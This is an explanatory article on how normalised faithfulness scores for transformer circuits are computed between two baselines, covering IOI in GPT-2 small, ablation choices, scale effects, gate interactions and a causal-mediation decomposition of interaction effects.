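# Linear interpolation in normalised circuit faithfulness scores

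## How a circuit is scored between two baselines

In mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, a circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a particular task. To test this claim, they disable everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still behaves as it did. They usually report the result as a normalised faithfulness score, which places the circuit's output on a straight line between two reference outputs. The score is 0 for a lower baseline, which lacks the information the task needs, and 1 for the full model, so a circuit whose output lies four-fifths of the way from the baseline to the full model scores 0.8.

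The score is calculated by linear interpolation between two baselines, and people commonly read it as the share of the behaviour that the circuit explains, such as 80%. Whether that reading is justified depends on the choice of baselines and on how the output moves between them. Published papers use the same upper baseline but different lower ones.

### Inside a small transformer

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has been the usual test bed. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) read from this stream and add their outputs back to it. The attention heads, 12 in each of the model's 12 layers, carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while the MLPs transform the vector at each position separately. After the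 last layer, a normalisation step and a final matrix turn the vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the model can be drawn as a graph in which each node (a head or an MLP) has an edge to every later node. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Circuits are given as lists of either nodes or edges.

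### Indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). It performs indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should continue a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

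The logit difference suits this work because components add their outputs to the residual stream. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the other components have already contributed. The logit difference also ignores anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a signal that a name comes next. However, it can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit did not increase.

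Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers, which take over the copying only if the regular ones are knocked out.

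To run the circuit alone, the researchers ablated every attention head outside it. They replaced each of those heads' activations with its average over a second set of prompts, the ABC prompts, which keep the sentence templates but use three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name occurs twice, so there is no correct indirect object. The averages therefore preserve the grammar and the presence of names, but not which names appear or that one is repeated. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have preserved the repetition, since every IOI prompt has it. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs, although knocking out all of them after the first layer stops the model from doing the task.

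Ablating everything outside the circuit changed the logit difference by 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's 3.56. This is the source of the much-quoted figure that the IOI circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, although the formal measure in the 2022 work was the absolute gap of 0.46. The researchers did not treat a small gap as sufficient. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, which they called comparable, but it was easier to show that this circuit left out parts the model uses. They did so with a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. Even the full circuit failed the hardest form of the test, in which a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by up to 3.09.

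IOI is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong, and because a single-token answer is easy to score.

### What replaces the missing parts

Mean ablation is one of several ways to replace an activation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, an arbitrary value that later components may never have received in training, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation from another input, typically a matched corrupted prompt. A fourth method adds random noise to the token embeddings and uses the resulting activations.

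The choice of ablation changes what a circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions. Zero ablation removes that information, so the edge must belong to the circuit. Under resample ablation, the replacement activation contains the same positional information as the original, so the edge can be left out. Each answer is correct for the ablation used. Researchers must also decide whether to ablate nodes or edges, and whether to ablate them at every token position or only at some. When Miller and colleagues tabulated these choices for seven earlier studies, no two had used the same combination.

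The score depends just as much on the corrupted prompt, because the corrupted run sets its zero. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally probable. For subject-verb agreement, they change "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet", which makes the model favour the opposite verb form. A score of zero therefore means roughly no preference in IOI but a reversed preference in subject-verb agreement.

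### Ablating the complement or restoring the circuit

Researchers can test a circuit in two ways. They can run the model on the clean prompt, corrupt everything outside the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives. Or they can run the model on the corrupted prompt, insert the circuit's saved clean activations, and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric, even though both are scored between the same two runs.

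A simple example is a component C that fires only if both A and B do. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B still activates C.

The difference can be even larger for whole circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which responds to the pair. Suppose the proposed circuit contains only the neuron. Inserting its clean activation into a corrupted run fully restores the answer, because that activation already includes the head's effect. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run loses the answer, because the neuron then has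 to compute its activation from corrupted inputs. Miller and colleagues make the same point about edges. Restoring clean activations lets the clean signal pass through edges outside the circuit, while ablating those edges confines the signal to the circuit. A high score from restoration is therefore weaker evidence that the circuit is complete than a high score from ablation.

Either kind of intervention can also target the other set of components. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ablate the circuit itself and score what remains, with an ideal score of 0. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) report the fraction of the clean-to-corrupted difference that disappears when they ablate the circuit. That fraction equals 1 minus the complement's score, so its ideal value is 1.

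### Three zero points

Write m for the metric, usually the logit difference averaged over prompts. The versions of the score in common use all have one form:

f = (m(circuit) − lower baseline) / (m(full model) − lower baseline)

The score's denominator is the difference between the full model's metric and the lower baseline's. Versions of the score use different lower baselines, but in all of them a score of 1 means that the circuit's metric equals the full model's.

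The plain ratio sets the lower baseline to 0, so that f = m(circuit) / m(full model). Miller and colleagues write out this formula for the IOI circuit as the "logit difference recovered", and the circuit's score of 87% is 3.10 / 3.56. A score of zero means that the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits. This zero point comes from the metric alone, so no run of the model has to produce such an output.

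Hanna and colleagues use the full model's metric on the corrupted prompts instead:

f = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted run)) / (m(clean run) − m(corrupted run))

Normalisation puts the six tasks on a common scale, since some use logit differences and others use differences in probability. A score of zero means that the circuit, given the clean prompt, does no better than the whole model given the corrupted one.

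Marks and colleagues put the empty circuit at zero, that is, the model with every component in scope ablated:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

They use mean ablation, and describe the empty circuit as the model's "prior" performance when it has information about the task but not about the particular input. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use the same formula but take the replacement activations from counterfactual prompts. They prefer the formula to a raw difference such as the 0.46 above because it gives the values 0 and 1 a meaning. They also use it to build two summary measures, CPR and CMD, which cover many circuit sizes.

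These zeros sometimes coincide. In the procedure of Hanna and colleagues, each node receives current activations along the edges in the circuit and corrupted activations along all others. With no edges in the circuit, every input is corrupted, so the empty circuit is the same as the corrupted run. Under mean ablation, the empty circuit and the corrupted run generally differ, because averaged activations need not produce the output of any actual prompt. They also differ when some components are out of scope, as the MLPs were for Wang and colleagues. The plain ratio matches the corrupted-run version whenever the corruption brings the logit difference to about 0, as swapping "John" for "Sally" should. The two scores differ sharply when the corruption reverses the answer. If the model's logit for "is" exceeds its logit for "are" on one prompt by as much as it falls short on the other, a circuit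 that gives both words equal logits scores 0 on the plain ratio and 0.5 on the corrupted-run version.

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 on clean prompts and −1.0 on corrupted ones, and the empty circuit under mean ablation has 0.5. Suppose also that one circuit reaches 3.3 and a weaker one reaches 1.0.

| Lower baseline | Its value | Endpoint gap | Circuit at 3.3 | Circuit at 1.0 |
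|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference of 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Corrupted run | −1.0 | 5.0 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Empty circuit | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.14 |

The outputs are the same in every row. Lowering the baseline raises the score of any circuit that falls short of the full model, and the effect grows with the shortfall. The weaker circuit can therefore be reported as recovering 40% or 14% of the behaviour, depending on which baseline is chosen by convention.

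### When a circuit counts as faithful

Researchers often use the score as a pass/fail test. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's edges and recover at least 85% of its performance. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu apply the same 85% threshold to circuits for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much larger model than GPT-2 small, with the corrupted run as zero. In the invented example, the stronger circuit passes this test when the corrupted run is the baseline but fails with either of the other baselines.

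Real circuits can score this close to the threshold. A refusal circuit from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu scored 84.87% with 8,699 edges, and a version with 10,699 edges scored 85.61%. Only the larger version meets the criterion, though the two scores differ by less than the change of baseline shifted the score in the table.

A floor of 85% also sets no upper limit, so a circuit whose output goes well beyond the full model's still passes. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models detect arithmetic errors, accepts a circuit only if its score, a plain ratio averaged over prompts, falls between 99% and 101%. The search ranks edges by estimated importance, starts with the top 100 and adds 20 at a time until the score enters that range. For every model studied, 100 to 900 edges were enough, less than 0.1% of the total. Because the search stops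 at the first circuit within the range, it doesn't show whether the score would have stayed there with more edges.

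## What the formula assumes and what only its interpretation assumes

Whichever lower baseline a researcher picks, the score has the same algebra. Write L for the lower baseline, F for the full model's metric and m(C) for the circuit's metric, so that f = (m(C) − L) / (F − L). Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

m(C) = (1 − f) L + f F

In this linear interpolation, the circuit's output is a mix of the two baselines with weights that add up to 1, and f is the weight on the full model. With L = −1.0 and F = 4.0, a circuit at 3.3 scores 0.86, because 0.14 × (−1.0) + 0.86 × 4.0 = 3.3. A circuit at 6.0 scores 1.4, and the equation still holds, with weights of −0.4 and 1.4. Every possible output has exactly one f as long as the endpoint gap F − L is not zero.

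As algebra, the formula assumes nothing about the network. It changes the units of the metric, much as the Celsius scale puts the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100. A circuit can score 1.4 under the formula, just as an oven can be at 180 °C.

The value of f does not depend on the metric's original units. Adding a constant to m, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, affects the numerator and denominator in the same way, so f stays the same. The sign of the metric doesn't matter either. Mueller and colleagues define m as the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer minus the logit of the correct answer, the reverse of the usual order, and get the same f.

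The straight line in the formula joins two output numbers. Computing f requires measuring the circuit, the lower baseline and the full model, but not what the model would do at points in between. Some circuit-search methods do rely on a linear approximation inside the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the loss on the clean input to estimate how much corrupting that edge would change the loss. The estimate is exact only if the loss responds linearly. Hanna and colleagues point out that the loss can be flat at the clean activation even though corrupting the edge clearly changes it. Their variant, EAP-IG, therefore averages the gradient over five blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. A poor linear estimate may lead the search to pick the wrong edges, but the score of the resulting circuit is still a correct measurement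 because it comes from running that circuit.

### Four claims from one number

Researchers use a score of 0.80 to support several different claims, and most of them need more than the algebra.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The circuit's output lies four-fifths of the way from the lower baseline to the full model | The endpoint gap is not zero |
| The circuit contains 80% of the mechanism | There is a defined amount of mechanism, and the output rises linearly with it |
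| Going from 0.60 to 0.80 is as much progress as going from 0.20 to 0.40 | Equal differences in the metric stand for equal amounts of progress |
| A circuit that scores 0.50 and a separate one that scores 0.30 will score 0.80 together | The two circuits do not interact |

Only the claim about position follows from the formula. The others may be true of a particular model and task, but they need separate evidence.

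### Shares that do not add up

The claim about addition is the easiest to test on paper. The earlier component with two inputs, A and B, is an AND gate if it needs both and an OR gate if one is enough. Suppose the metric is 0 when both inputs are corrupted and 1 when both are clean, and we start from the corrupted run. In the AND gate, restoring either input alone gives a score of 0, but restoring both gives 1. In the OR gate, restoring either input alone gives 1, and restoring both still gives 1.

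*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose value is the sum of its inputs. If the two inputs contribute equally, each scores 0.5.

| Gate | A restored | B restored | Sum of the two scores | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Every score in the table gives the correct position of the output. The separate scores can be read as shares of a whole only for the ADDER gate. The interaction, which is the joint score minus the sum of the separate scores, is +1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate.

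Starting from the clean run and corrupting one input at a time gives the opposite results, with each input seeming to account for 100% of the AND gate's behaviour and 0% of the OR gate's. One researcher could therefore report that A contributes nothing to the AND gate and another that it contributes everything, and both would have measured correctly. Because A's effect depends on the state of B, no fixed share of the gate's behaviour belongs to A alone.

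Real models contain both positive and negative interactions. Chen and colleagues identified sets of edges in GPT-2 small that behave like each of the three gates. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) includes a separate interaction term in the total effect of switching from one prompt to another.

### What an amount of mechanism would be

The claim that a circuit contains 80% of a mechanism requires a measure of how much of the mechanism is present, equal to 0 for the empty circuit, 1 for the full model and 0.8 for this circuit. The score equals that measure only if the output rises in proportion to the amount of the mechanism present.

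Even in small circuits, the score need not be proportional to the number of components. Chen and colleagues draw a toy circuit with four inputs. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. If each gate contributes 1 when it fires, the output is 0 when every input is corrupted and 2 when every input is clean. The table gives the scores of some partial circuits.

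| Inputs kept clean | Share of inputs | Output | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 25% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A1, A2 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A1, A3, A4 | 75% | 1 | 0.5 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 75% | 2 | 1.0 |

A circuit with one input scores the same as a circuit with three, and two circuits with three inputs score 0.5 and 1.0. The circuit with a perfect score leaves out A4, although the model uses A4 the same way it uses A3. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of each AND and ADDER gate but only one edge of each OR gate. Which edge it contains can depend on the search order or the random starting values. Two circuits can therefore both score 1 but include different parts of the model, which is why Wang and colleagues also tested completeness.

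The claim holds here if the amount of mechanism is instead defined as the share of gates that fire. The score equals that share in all four rows because the output is a plain sum of the gates. However, choosing this definition requires knowing how the toy circuit works, and the purpose of the research is to find out how a circuit works. Researchers could instead define the amount of mechanism as whatever moves the metric. The output would then be linear in it by definition, but "80% of the mechanism" would mean only that the output lies 80% of the way between its two endpoints.

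Researchers also don't expect a real circuit's score to be proportional to its number of edges. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 85% of the performance from 1–2% of the edges, and search methods try to put the most influential edges first. Heimersheim and Nanda consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. They treat performance and the share of the model used as separate quantities, which a single percentage for "the mechanism" merges.

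A score can also rise when the circuit has recovered nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the corrupted model probably gives a high probability to the wrong answer. Any intervention that damages the model indiscriminately makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's probability and raises the logit difference. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A model so badly damaged that it gives both answers the same logit has a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.5. Its output is halfway between the baselines, but it contains none of the mechanism that picks the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers, which would show that the right answer's logit had not risen.

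### Equal steps on unequal scales

The claim about equal progress depends on the metric. Changing the units in which logits are measured leaves f unchanged, but measuring probabilities instead of logits can change it substantially, because the relationship between the two is nonlinear.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, with logits a and b. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the difference in probability is

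(eᵃ − eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = tanh((a − b) / 2)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 0 and flattens out towards −1 and 1. If the lower baseline has a logit difference of 0 and the full model has 4, the same outputs receive these scores:

| Logit difference | Probability difference | f in logits | f in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
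| 4 | 0.964 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.04 |

The two scores agree only at the baselines, where the formula makes them equal. The first two logits of improvement raise the logit score by 0.50 and the probability score by 0.79, while the next two raise them by 0.50 and 0.21. The scores differ even more above the full model, where a circuit with twice the full model's logit difference overshoots by 1.00 in logits but only 0.04 in probabilities. The probability overshoot could hardly be larger, because a probability difference cannot exceed 1 and the full model's is already 0.964.

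This affects the usual pass mark of 0.85. With the same baselines, a score of 0.85 in probabilities corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3, which is a score of 0.58 in logits. A score of 0.85 in logits corresponds to 0.97 in probabilities. Hanna and colleagues apply the score to IOI, gender bias and capital cities in logits, and to subject-verb agreement, hypernyms and a date-completion task called greater-than in probabilities. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) likewise applies one formula to a logit difference for IOI and a probability difference for greater-than. Normalisation gives all these tasks the same 0 and 1, but it does not make 0.85 equally hard to reach. The difference in difficulty depends on each task's baselines, since the curve is almost straight when both are close to 0.

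A real vocabulary has many more than two tokens, so the probability difference also depends on the combined probability P of the two candidate answers. It equals P × tanh((a − b) / 2). Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6 and "John" 0.2, and a circuit gives them 0.3 and 0.1. "Mary" is three times as likely as "John" in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and f is 1 when computed from logits. But the probability difference has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, so with a lower baseline of 0, f is 0.5 when computed from probabilities. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference as their metric, and a figure caption correctly describes a score of 1 as an equal logit difference, but their text incorrectly describes it as identical probability differences between the two answers.

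There is a good argument that logits are the more natural scale for studying a transformer. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) explains that each token's logit is the dot product of the last layer's normalised vector with a fixed vector for that token. Subtracting two log-probabilities cancels the term they share, so the difference is linear in the normalised vector. A component can therefore add a fixed amount to the logit difference but not to the probability. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

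The argument applies only to the final step. The normalisation before it divides by the size of the whole vector, so each component's contribution depends somewhat on the others. Heimersheim and Nanda call the logit difference "mostly linear" in the residual stream and acknowledge exceptions, such as a component that adjusts its output to the logit difference already present. Experiments are needed to determine whether the output also changes linearly with earlier activations. The right scale also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how often a model will produce the right word when sampling cares about probability, which barely rises between 4 and 8 logits.

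The choice of scale affects whether two components seem to interact. Suppose each of two components adds 2 to a logit difference that starts at 0. In logits they score 0.50 each and 1.00 together, as an ADDER gate should. In probabilities they score 0.79 each but still 1.00 together, so they look partly redundant. This apparent interaction comes only from the nonlinear conversion of logits to probabilities. Changing the scale cannot remove the interactions in AND and OR gates, because restoring one input leaves the output exactly at one of the two baselines, which score 0 and 1 on every scale.

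### When rankings survive

Many uses of the score need only the order of the circuits. For two circuits with metrics m₁ and m₂,

f₁ − f₂ = (m₁ − m₂) / (F − L)

Normalisation preserves the order of circuits tested on the same model with the same prompts and baselines, as long as the endpoint gap (the full model's metric minus the lower baseline's) is positive. Changing the lower baseline changes the scores but not the order, provided the gap stays positive and the circuits' own outputs stay the same. If the gap is negative, the order reverses and a higher f means a lower metric.

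All the prompts also have to share the same gap. When researchers score each prompt separately and then average the scores, each prompt has its own gap, and the same change in the metric changes the score more where the gap is small. Ranking circuits by their average score can then give a different order from ranking them by their average metric.

Moving from logits to probabilities is a larger change, but tanh is an increasing function, so on a single prompt the circuit with the higher logit difference also has the higher probability difference. Averaging over prompts can reverse that order. Suppose the lower baseline is 0 and the full model is 4 on each of two prompts. Circuit A has a logit difference of 2 on both prompts, while circuit B has 5 on one and −0.5 on the other. B then has the higher mean logit difference, but A has the higher mean probability difference.

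| Circuit | Logit differences | f in logits | f in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| B | 5 and −0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

B scores higher than A in logits but much lower in probabilities. The two scales rank the circuits the same way on each prompt, but they give different weights to B's lead on the first and its deficit on the second. In logits, the lead of 3 outweighs the deficit of 2.5. In probabilities, the lead adds little because the curve is almost flat there, while the drop from 2 to −0.5 lowers B's score a lot. Counting correct answers would also favour A, which is right on both prompts, while B is right on only one.

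A change of scale can reverse the ranking of two circuits' average scores only if each circuit does better than the other on at least one prompt. If one circuit does at least as well on every prompt and better on some, it has the higher average on any strictly increasing scale. Readers would need the score for each prompt, not just the average, to check whether a reversal is possible.

A further problem arises when the best circuit is the one closest to the full model rather than the one with the highest score. *Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a score of this kind for circuits that explain a single prompt, called Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF). With the corrupted run as the lower baseline, it can be written in terms of f:

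NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

A circuit with f = 0.7 and a circuit with f = 1.3 both have an NDF of 0.7, and any circuit with f above 2 or below 0 has an NDF of 0. NDF ranks circuits in the same order as f up to f = 1 and in the opposite order above it, so a circuit with f = 0.9 scores higher than one with f = 1.3. This is reasonable if the circuit is meant to reproduce the model, since behaving more strongly than the model is also an error.

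Rankings by distance change more easily than rankings by f. In the earlier example, the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the two circuits have logit differences of 2 and 8. The circuit at 2 has the higher NDF in logits (0.5 against 0), but the circuit at 8 has the higher NDF in probabilities (0.96 against 0.79). The order changes on a single prompt, without any averaging, because the curve compresses the distance above the full model much more than the distance below it. The order stays the same if both circuits lie on the same side of the full model. CMD also uses the distance between f and 1, so its rankings can change in the same way.

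The discussion so far concerns whether a change of scale preserves the order of the outputs. Even if it does, the circuit with the better output may not be the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score behaves worse on held-out data.

### The defence that the score only gives a position

The score gives an output's position between two baselines, and the formula always calculates that position correctly. Most of these difficulties, including those with AND gates, curved scales and redundant parts, arise only when people interpret the position as something else.

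The reply is correct about the formula, and some researchers word their results to match it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the "clean-to-corrupt performance difference", which names both ends of the scale. They report values above 100% as overshoot, without clipping them, and acknowledge that different endpoints would produce a different circuit. In one experiment the corrupted endpoint is the model with a "refusal direction" removed from its activations, so they call the result a reconstruction circuit and do not assume that refusal arises in the same way from an ordinary prompt. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* likewise describes a score of zero as reproducing the fully corrupted baseline.

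Using the score as a pass mark is also compatible with this defence. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits in four models that distinguish living from non-living things, and in each case selects the smallest "sufficient" circuit with a score of at least 85%. This doesn't require assuming that steps are equal or that shares add up, provided that "sufficient" means enough to bring the output to that point.

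Other descriptions leave out the lower baseline. Hanna and colleagues, whom Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu cite for the 85% rule, state it as recovering at least 85% of model performance. This is equivalent to a score of at least 0.85 only when the lower baseline is 0. In the gender-bias task of Hanna and colleagues, the corrupted prompt makes the model favour the opposite pronoun, so the lower baseline is negative. If the logit difference is 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones, a circuit with a score of 0.85 has a logit difference of 0.15 × (−3) + 0.85 × 3 = 2.1. That is 85% of the way between the baselines but only 70% of the full model's logit difference.

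Saying that a circuit "explains" performance is a stronger interpretation still. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which compares how vision-language models handle images and text, defines faithfulness as the proportion of the full model's task performance "explained by the circuit". It adds that normalisation typically keeps the score between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't impose these limits, so scores that stay within them do so because of the circuits studied. Mueller and colleagues introduce faithfulness as the extent to which a circuit explains the model's behaviour, and later describe their formula more precisely as the proportion of the divergence in m between the empty circuit and the full model that the circuit recovers.

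The mismatch between the formula and its interpretation is clearest when a score is far from 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, study sentences that at first seem to have one grammatical structure and turn out to have another. They describe faithfulness as the proportion of the model's behaviour that the circuit explains, but report scores of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits in a small model, Pythia-70m, and a proportion cannot exceed 1. They interpret 0.20 as recovering 20% of the full model's logit difference, and 3.48 as a logit difference over 300% higher than the full model's. Neither percentage follows from the score alone, because both also depend on the empty circuit's logit difference. If the empty circuit has a logit difference of 1 and the full model has 2, a score of 0.20 means a logit difference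 of 1.2, which is 60% of the full model's. If the empty circuit has 0, a score of 3.48 means a logit difference 248% higher than the full model's. These conversions hold only for a single prompt, since the published scores are averages of ratios.

Hanna and Mueller's conclusions do not depend on this wording. They infer that the circuits lack important parts only from the distance between the scores and 1, and they do not claim to have found the full mechanism. The wording matters more when a score is close to 1, because the score can then plausibly be read as a share. A reader told that a circuit explains 80% of a behaviour will naturally conclude that the rest of the model explains the other 20%, but the two scores need not add up to 1. In an OR gate, each input scores 1 on its own, and in an AND gate each scores 0.

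## Why the shares of separate components do not add up

The AND and OR gates show that separate scores don't always add up, but they don't show how large the discrepancy is in a trained language model. Effects in medical statistics can also fail to add up. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug works only together with a protein that it activates. Its direct effect and its effect through the protein are both zero, even though the drug works.

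Causal mediation analysis is the branch of statistics that separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, from the part that does not. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues apply it to activation patching, which means replacing a component's activation with its value from another run. They derive an exact expression for the part of an effect that belongs to no single component, and measure that part in GPT-2.

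### Four runs for one component

Here a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, Y is the output metric and M is one component, such as an attention head. M(a) is the component's activation on the clean prompt. The bypass of M is everything that reaches the later layers without going through M. An attention head's bypass consists of the residual stream entering its layer and the other heads in that layer. Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

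The component and its bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four runs. The table shows them for L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9, counting from zero), one of the three name movers in the IOI circuit. The corrupted prompts are ABC prompts, and the last column gives each run's logit difference minus that of the corrupted run.

| Run | Bypass | M | Notation | Result for L9H9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
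| Clean run | clean | clean | Y(a) | 3.68 |
| M corrupted in the clean run | clean | corrupted | Y(a, M(a′)) | 3.39 |
| M restored in the corrupted run | corrupted | clean | Y(a′, M(a)) | 2.58 |
| Corrupted run | corrupted | corrupted | Y(a′) | 0 |

The figure of 3.68 is the published drop in the logit difference when all 144 heads take their corrupted values. Replacing every head's value must give the same output as the corrupted run. Only attention heads carry information between token positions, and the last token is the same in both prompts, so the last position receives exactly what it receives in the corrupted run.

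Restoring M in the corrupted run measures the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Corrupting M in the clean run measures the natural indirect effect:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

For L9H9, the PIE is 2.575 and the NIE is 0.294, which are 70% and 8% of the endpoint gap. Both experiments switch the same activation between the same two values, but the rest of the model is in a different state in each. The effect is large in the corrupted run because L9H9 is the only component that carries the right name, and small in the clean run because the rest of the model performs nearly as well without it.

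The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. For L9H9, INT is −2.281. A negative INT means the component matters less when the rest of the model is clean, and a positive one means the rest of the model amplifies the component's effect.

The total effect of switching prompts also includes the pure direct effect, PDE = Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which goes through the bypass alone. The three parts add up exactly to the total effect, PIE + PDE + INT = 2.575 + 3.386 − 2.281 = 3.68. INT depends on the state of both the head and its bypass, so it cannot be assigned to either one.

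In medical statistics, the same expression is called the mediated interaction, for instance in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*. The names of the other terms vary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "PIE" for what Pearl originally called the "natural indirect effect". Their NIE follows a later convention of the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which they chose because components are now usually ranked by corrupting them in a clean run.

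### Interaction as curvature

The later layers receive only the sum, z, of what M and its bypass write to the residual stream. Let Ψ be the function that the rest of the model computes from z to the metric. For simplicity, suppose that z is a single number, that it is 0 in the corrupted run, and that switching to the clean prompt adds 1 through M and 2 through the bypass.

If Ψ(z) = 3z, the clean run gives 9, restoring M gives 3, corrupting M gives 6 and the corrupted run gives 0. The interaction is 9 − 3 − 6 + 0 = 0. If Ψ(z) = z², the four outputs are 9, 1, 4 and 0, and the interaction is 4. When Ψ is curved, the effect of changing M depends on the starting value of z, which the bypass determines.

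In a real model z is a vector. Write δ_M for the change in M's output between the two prompts and δ_B for the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the values of z in the four runs. In the example with z², the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the formula gives 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. They prove the formula by writing INT as the effect of moving M when the bypass is clean minus the effect of moving M when the bypass is corrupted. Each effect is the integral of a slope, and the difference between the slopes is the integral of a second derivative.

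The formula also limits the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

If Ψ is affine on the parallelogram, meaning linear plus a constant, the interaction is zero no matter how far apart the runs are. It is also zero if switching prompts leaves M or its bypass unchanged, or if their effects add. Otherwise it tends to grow with the distance between the runs. Because the formula multiplies two distances, halving both would cut the interaction to a quarter if the curvature stayed the same. When the researchers moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, which fits the formula because only δ_M was changing.

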